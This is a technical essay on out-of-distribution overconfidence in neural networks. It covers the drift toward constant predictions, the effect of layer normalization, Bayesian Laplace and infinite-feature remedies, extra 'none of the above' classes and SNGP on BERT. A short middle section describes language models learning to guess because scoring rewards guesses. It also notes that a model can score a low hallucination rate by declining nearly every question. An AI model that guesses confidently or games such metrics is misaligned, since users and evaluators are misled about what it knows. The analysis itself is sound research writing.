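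The experiments covered eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as noise, ImageNet classes shown as sketches or artistic renditions, household objects in different visual styles, skin images from different countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main model's predictions usually were to the constant.

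Some of the models predicted a number together with a variance. The best constant prediction for these models has a large variance, and their predicted variance rose as the inputs became more unusual, so the effect isn't just a general shrinking of outputs.

The only transformer tested was DistilBERT, which classified the Amazon reviews. Its results are weak evidence because Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong. If a model's average confidence were 0.8 on correct answers and 0.6 on errors, keeping only the errors would lower the average even if the new users wrote exactly like the old ones. The drift toward a constant is therefore well supported for convolutional networks but not for transformers.

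A constant prediction can be confident. If 95% of the training labels belong to one class, a classifier that ignores its input should give that class a probability of 95%. Drifting toward this constant prediction could therefore make a model more confident on unfamiliar inputs.

### Features that shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by looking inside image networks. During training, each layer's weights come to respond strongly to a small set of directions, and familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly along them. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie less along these directions, so multiplying those features by the weights gives a smaller result. After several layers, little of the input's signal remains, and the output depends mostly on the biases. When they computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant prediction.

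The same pattern appeared in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with layer normalization. This makes sense because normalization fixes a vector's length but not its direction. If 90% of a familiar vector's squared length lies in the directions the weights respond to, and only 10% of an unfamiliar vector's does, the unfamiliar one produces a signal about a third as strong. The same could happen before a transformer's readout, but the paper's feature measurements don't include transformers.

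The result doesn't contradict the ray-scaling theorem, because noise and blur leave pixel values in their usual range, while the theorem applies when α is large. A convolutional network can become less confident as noise increases and still approach certainty on the noisy image multiplied by 10,000. The paper's theory shows how this is possible. It studies ReLU networks without biases on inputs of length at most 1. In such a network, scaling an input from length 1 to length 1,000 makes its output 1,000 times larger, even if the output was weak at length 1.

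Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial MNIST digits, altered to mislead the classifier, had larger features and predictions farther from the constant. Random black and white specks on photographs of faces had the same effect, and the model estimated higher ages as the specks increased. The researchers suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong response if it contains a pattern the network has learned to detect.

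Transformers trained on in-context regression provide a separate check. Their training targets are symmetric around zero, so the best constant prediction is zero. Predictions for distant queries approached constants, but these were not always near zero. Naim and colleagues measured limits of −1.134 and 2.035 for the degree-4 model with a nonlinear encoder and readout. Its training targets have a standard deviation of about 0.77, so the second limit is more than two and a half standard deviations from zero. Far along a ray, the encoder, the final normalization and the readout determine the limit, and training does not push that limit toward zero.

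### Are deployed language models overconfident for this reason?

Studies of nonsense text have found that it makes language models more confident in some cases and less confident in others. If the ray-scaling argument explained overconfidence in chatbots, the gaps between their logits should keep growing as prompts become less like the training text. But text can't be scaled along a ray, and a final normalization limits the gaps in nearly all widely used language models.

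Training offers more direct explanations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that none of three popular chatbots gave the correct title or year when asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation. The paper shows that the usual training objectives lead to errors even when the training text contains none, and its analysis doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

Scoring can add to the problem by rewarding guesses. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. A model trained or selected for such scores will learn to guess. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

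Fine-tuning can also change a model's confidence without changing its architecture. When Baroni and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further with its normalization intact, its predictions became more concentrated but hardly more accurate. Preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that raters like, may have a similar effect if raters favor answers that sound confident.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures how often models guess. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. Even the most accurate model on the firm's list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers only 67% of the questions correctly, so its rate is calculated from the other third.

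These rates don't measure softmax confidence. A wrong name counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

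## Do remedies built on the argument still work in a transformer?

Researchers have designed several uncertainty methods to counter the growth of logits along a ray. In a transformer with a final normalization, the normalization already stops this growth. But it also removes the information about size that most of these methods rely on, so their uncertainty estimates can stop changing with an input's distance from the data.

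### A classifier that becomes uncertain with distance

The model for these remedies is the radial basis function network. Its logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ · exp(−s‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training inputs xₗ, the aₖₗ are learned weights, and s sets how quickly a training input's influence fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |aₖₗ − aⱼₗ| over all pairs of classes. Two logits then never differ by more than A · exp(−sr²).

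From this, Hein and colleagues derive an explicit distance in their Theorem 3.2. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/s) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With two classes, A = 100 and s = 1, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 at any distance beyond 2.92. Hein and colleagues call finding a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

Applying such a classifier to normalized features weakens it. Two vectors of length √d are at most 2√d apart. The toy network has two features, so the maximum distance is 2.83, and no input reaches the required 2.92. With 768 features the maximum is 55.4, which is enough, but only a change of direction can produce a large distance. Moving further along a ray eventually stops changing the distance.

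### A Gaussian over the weights

An ordinary trained network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions they give. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, study two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. In the cheapest version, only the last layer's weights are uncertain. If φ is the feature vector entering that layer, and the weights have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the logit has mean μ · φ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the probabilities gives about the same confidence as a single logit of

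z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far out on a ray, the features of a ReLU network usually grow in proportion to α. The numerator then grows as α and the variance as α², so the square root also grows as α and the ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit of |z| is at most ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights.

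In the toy network, we treat the gap between the two logits as a single logit with mean weights (−1, 1), and let Σ be the identity matrix. The features (3α, 4α) then give a variance of 25α². The confidence is 0.575 at α = 1 and approaches 0.579 as α grows, whereas without the Gaussian it approaches 1. The general bound is 0.905, which is loose here.

A common way to get the Gaussian is the Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and calculates Σ from the curvature of the loss. The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, and using it with the formula for z never changes which of the two classes the network predicts.

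Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the method on problems with more than two classes, which their theorems don't cover. They used images of uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, mean confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST. With a Gaussian over all layers, it was 55.6% for MNIST and 61.8% for CIFAR-10. A limit below 1 therefore does not guarantee low confidence.

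### Making the variance grow faster

The same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), proposed a stronger remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They attribute the remaining overconfidence to the network's finite number of ReLU units.

Imagine ReLU units whose corners lie at evenly spaced points c along a line, starting at zero, each with a small random weight. A unit contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)² once x has passed c, and nothing before that. If there are finitely many units, all of them are eventually on and the total variance grows as x². If closely spaced units continue forever, new ones keep switching on, and the total is proportional to

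∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

Kristiadi and colleagues add a random function with this variance to each logit, averaging over the input's coordinates. The variance is negligible near zero, where they centre the data, so ordinary predictions barely change. Far from the data, the mean logit grows as α and its standard deviation as α¹·⁵, so their ratio shrinks like 1/√α and every class probability tends to 1/K. Their Theorem 4 proves this for any number of classes, using standard approximations for the averaging. On all four image datasets, confidence fell to 1/K at modest values of α.

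The method depends on the logits growing no faster than linearly. In a network with one SwiGLU layer and no normalization, the logits and their Bayesian standard deviation both grow as α², so an extra standard deviation that grows as α¹·⁵ becomes negligible at large α. Confidence would then approach a constant that is usually above an even split.

### The variance after normalization

The variance φᵀΣφ is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ times ‖φ‖². A final normalization keeps ‖φ‖ at or below √d · max|γ| + ‖β‖, so the variance is bounded along a ray. The logits are bounded too, so a Bayesian last layer loses both the unlimited variance growth it relies on and the unlimited logit growth it was meant to counteract. In the toy network with RMSNorm, φ is (0.849, 1.131) and the variance is 2 at every α, compared with 25α² without normalization.

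The table shows the toy network's confidence. The last row adds the infinite-feature variance, (27 + 64)α³/6, calculated from the raw inputs.

| | No normalization, α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | RMSNorm, α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.731 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Gaussian over the last layer | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
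| Gaussian and infinite features | 0.561 | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

The Gaussian still lowers the confidence after RMSNorm, but by the same amount at every α. Extending it to all the weights wouldn't make the variance grow with α again. The variance would then depend on the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying an image by α makes the embedding α times as sensitive to its own weights, but the normalization that follows divides by a length that also grows with α, which offsets the increase.

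The infinite-feature method works better with normalization than without it, because the added variance keeps growing while the logits stay bounded. It could give an image transformer the even split of probability across classes that normalization alone doesn't provide. The method would need the pixel values from before any step that rescales each image by its own magnitude.

Kristiadi and colleagues found that when distance is measured at the input, the added variance grows too slowly near the data to affect ordinary unfamiliar images much, so they also calculate it from hidden layers. In a pre-norm image transformer, the hidden-layer variance would still grow if it came from the unnormalized residual stream at the patches, but it would level off if it came from a normalized vector or the class token. For text, the embedding table limits the variance at the input because each token's vector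 is fixed.

A Bayesian last layer does remain sensitive to direction. For two classes and a standard normal prior, the Laplace approximation gives

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples and pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. Directions that the training features cover well get a small variance, and the others keep nearly all of their prior variance.

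Suppose the toy network's blocks again add (5, 0), so the readout receives the normalized version of (3α + 5, 4α). Suppose also that the training data are 100 examples at α = 1. The variance is 0.04 at α = 1 and approaches 0.43 as α grows, because the features turn away from the training direction. This increase has only a tiny effect on the prediction. The limiting confidence is 0.565, compared with 0.570 without the Gaussian. A wider prior would lower the limiting confidence further, but Kristiadi and colleagues show that it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

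### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid and colleagues give the classifier an additional class that stands for "none of the above". Its logit is

w · G² + b

where G is the feature vector entering the readout, squared entry by entry, and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the length of G, while this one grows with its square.

In the toy network, if both weights are 0.1 and b is −5, the extra class has a probability of 0.1% at α = 1, 4.2% at α = 2 and 99.6% at α = 3. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the extra class has the highest probability far out on almost every ray. For networks in general, they prove only that no original class's probability tends to 1.

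The reasoning behind the weaker theorem also gives a cap that holds for every input. If m is the smallest weight in w, and class c has readout weights w_c and bias b_c, its lead over the extra class is at most

‖w_c‖ · ‖G‖ − m‖G‖² + b_c − b ≤ ‖w_c‖² / (4m) + b_c − b

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the input or on the layers that produced G, so the cap also holds for a SwiGLU transformer without normalization. The cap may be of little use if training makes m very small.

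After a final normalization, the extra class no longer has an advantage far from the data. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 produces vectors whose squared entries add up to d, apart from the effect of ε. If the weights in w are all equal, the extra logit is therefore the same for every input. In the toy network, the extra class gets a probability of 0.15% at every α. Unequal weights make its logit depend on direction, but it still can't grow. The weaker theorem remains true, but only because no logit can grow.

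For classifiers that read scaled patches, the mechanism would work again if the extra class took its features from before the final normalization and the other classes took theirs from after it. The extra logit would then grow while the others stayed bounded. In the toy network, the extra class's probability would be 1.5% at α = 1 and 96.5% at α = 2. This small change wouldn't work at a class token, because the residual stream stays bounded there.

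The other part of the method is training on outliers. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random images from outside the original classes. They compared this method with an extra class using an ordinary linear logit, and with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to assign outliers equal probability across classes. The table shows how many unfamiliar images passed a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. The realistic column averages over six test sets, mostly other image collections but also some noise.

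| | CIFAR-10, noise × 10,000 | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, noise × 10,000 | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 51.1% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0% | 5.7% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 25.9% |

The two kinds of extra class did about equally well on realistic images, so the benefit there comes from the outlier training, not from squaring the features. Squaring matters only for the scaled noise, where the linear version's 20% probably means it failed completely in one of five runs.

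Outlier training doesn't depend on features growing with the input, so it should also work in transformers. Normalization may make it more effective. A ReLU network trained on noise at ordinary brightness, as in ACET, still becomes certain when the input is scaled up far enough. In a normalized transformer, the logits converge as α grows, so training the model to be uncertain at one very large α would make it uncertain on the rest of that ray. It would also be more uncertain on nearby rays, but the training gives no guarantee for directions unlike any of the outliers.

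### Features that preserve distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, try to make deep networks behave like the radial basis function network. They argue that an even split across the classes is the safest prediction where the model has no information. With ten classes, any other prediction gives some class less than 10%, so it does worse than the even split if that class is correct.

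The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the readout with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose kernel determines how closely the values at two points are related. The kernel for feature vectors h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which approaches zero far from all the training features, so the mean logits also approach zero and the variance rises to its maximum. SNGP approximates the kernel with 1,024 or more random cosine features, which makes the uncertainty fluctuate somewhat.

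Inputs far from the data must also have features far from the training features. Liu and colleagues therefore require constants L₁ and L₂, both above zero, such that

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. A residual block x + g(x) satisfies this if g changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1. The distance between two inputs then shrinks by a factor of 1 − c at worst. Spectral normalization aims to enforce the limit by scaling down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too much. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.95, twelve blocks give an L₁ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For their convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues set the limit on the weight matrices to 6, which gives no guarantee.

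Layer normalization rules out any positive L₁, because in a pre-norm transformer the inputs αx and 2αx move further apart as α grows while their final features approach the same point. The Gaussian process then assigns both inputs the same uncertainty, which will be low if that point lies near the training features. In the toy network with RMSNorm and a training point at (3, 4), the input (3,000, 4,000) has a kernel value of 1, the same as the training point. The lowest possible value is 0.018, for inputs in the opposite direction.

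SNGP's implementation has the same limitation. In all their image and text experiments, Liu and colleagues applied layer normalization to the features just before the Gaussian process, so even on a convolutional network, the output layer couldn't depend on the overall size of the features.

Whether this is a defect depends on what counts as distance. Liu and colleagues want a measure that reflects meaning, such as the similarity of two sentences. By that standard, a brightened photograph is close to the original, so a model should treat the two alike. But a laboratory value a thousand times too high is far from the correct one, because its size carries the information.

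In the journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that strictly preserving distance is probably undesirable and is impossible in practice, since networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions. Their image experiments suggest that the distance condition matters less than the output layer. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.946 with an ordinary readout, 0.964 with a Gaussian process alone, and 0.960 with a Gaussian process and spectral normalization. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

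### How SNGP works on BERT

BERT, a transformer for text, normalizes the sum of each block's input and output. Liu and colleagues (2020) applied spectral normalization only to its pooler, the dense layer that processes the class token's final vector. They argued that BERT's pretraining already preserves distances well enough and that constraining the transformer layers might harm its predictions. The pooler has no skip connection, so the guarantee for residual blocks doesn't apply to it. Spectral normalization limits how much the pooler can stretch distances but doesn't stop it from collapsing them.

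The models had to sort users' requests into 150 kinds and recognize requests that belonged to none of them, after training only on the 150 kinds. Averaged over ten training runs, the AUROC for detecting the other requests was 0.897 for ordinary BERT, 0.922 with spectral normalization alone, 0.941 with a Gaussian process alone, and 0.969 with both. An ensemble of ten ordinary BERT models reached 0.964.

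So a method designed around distance can work on a transformer that doesn't preserve distances. The requests that BERT had to detect were ordinary sentences on other topics, and no vector in the test was unusually long. After normalization, a Gaussian process can separate such sentences from familiar ones only by the direction of their features, which was enough in this test. The result doesn't show that SNGP would detect an input far out on a ray.
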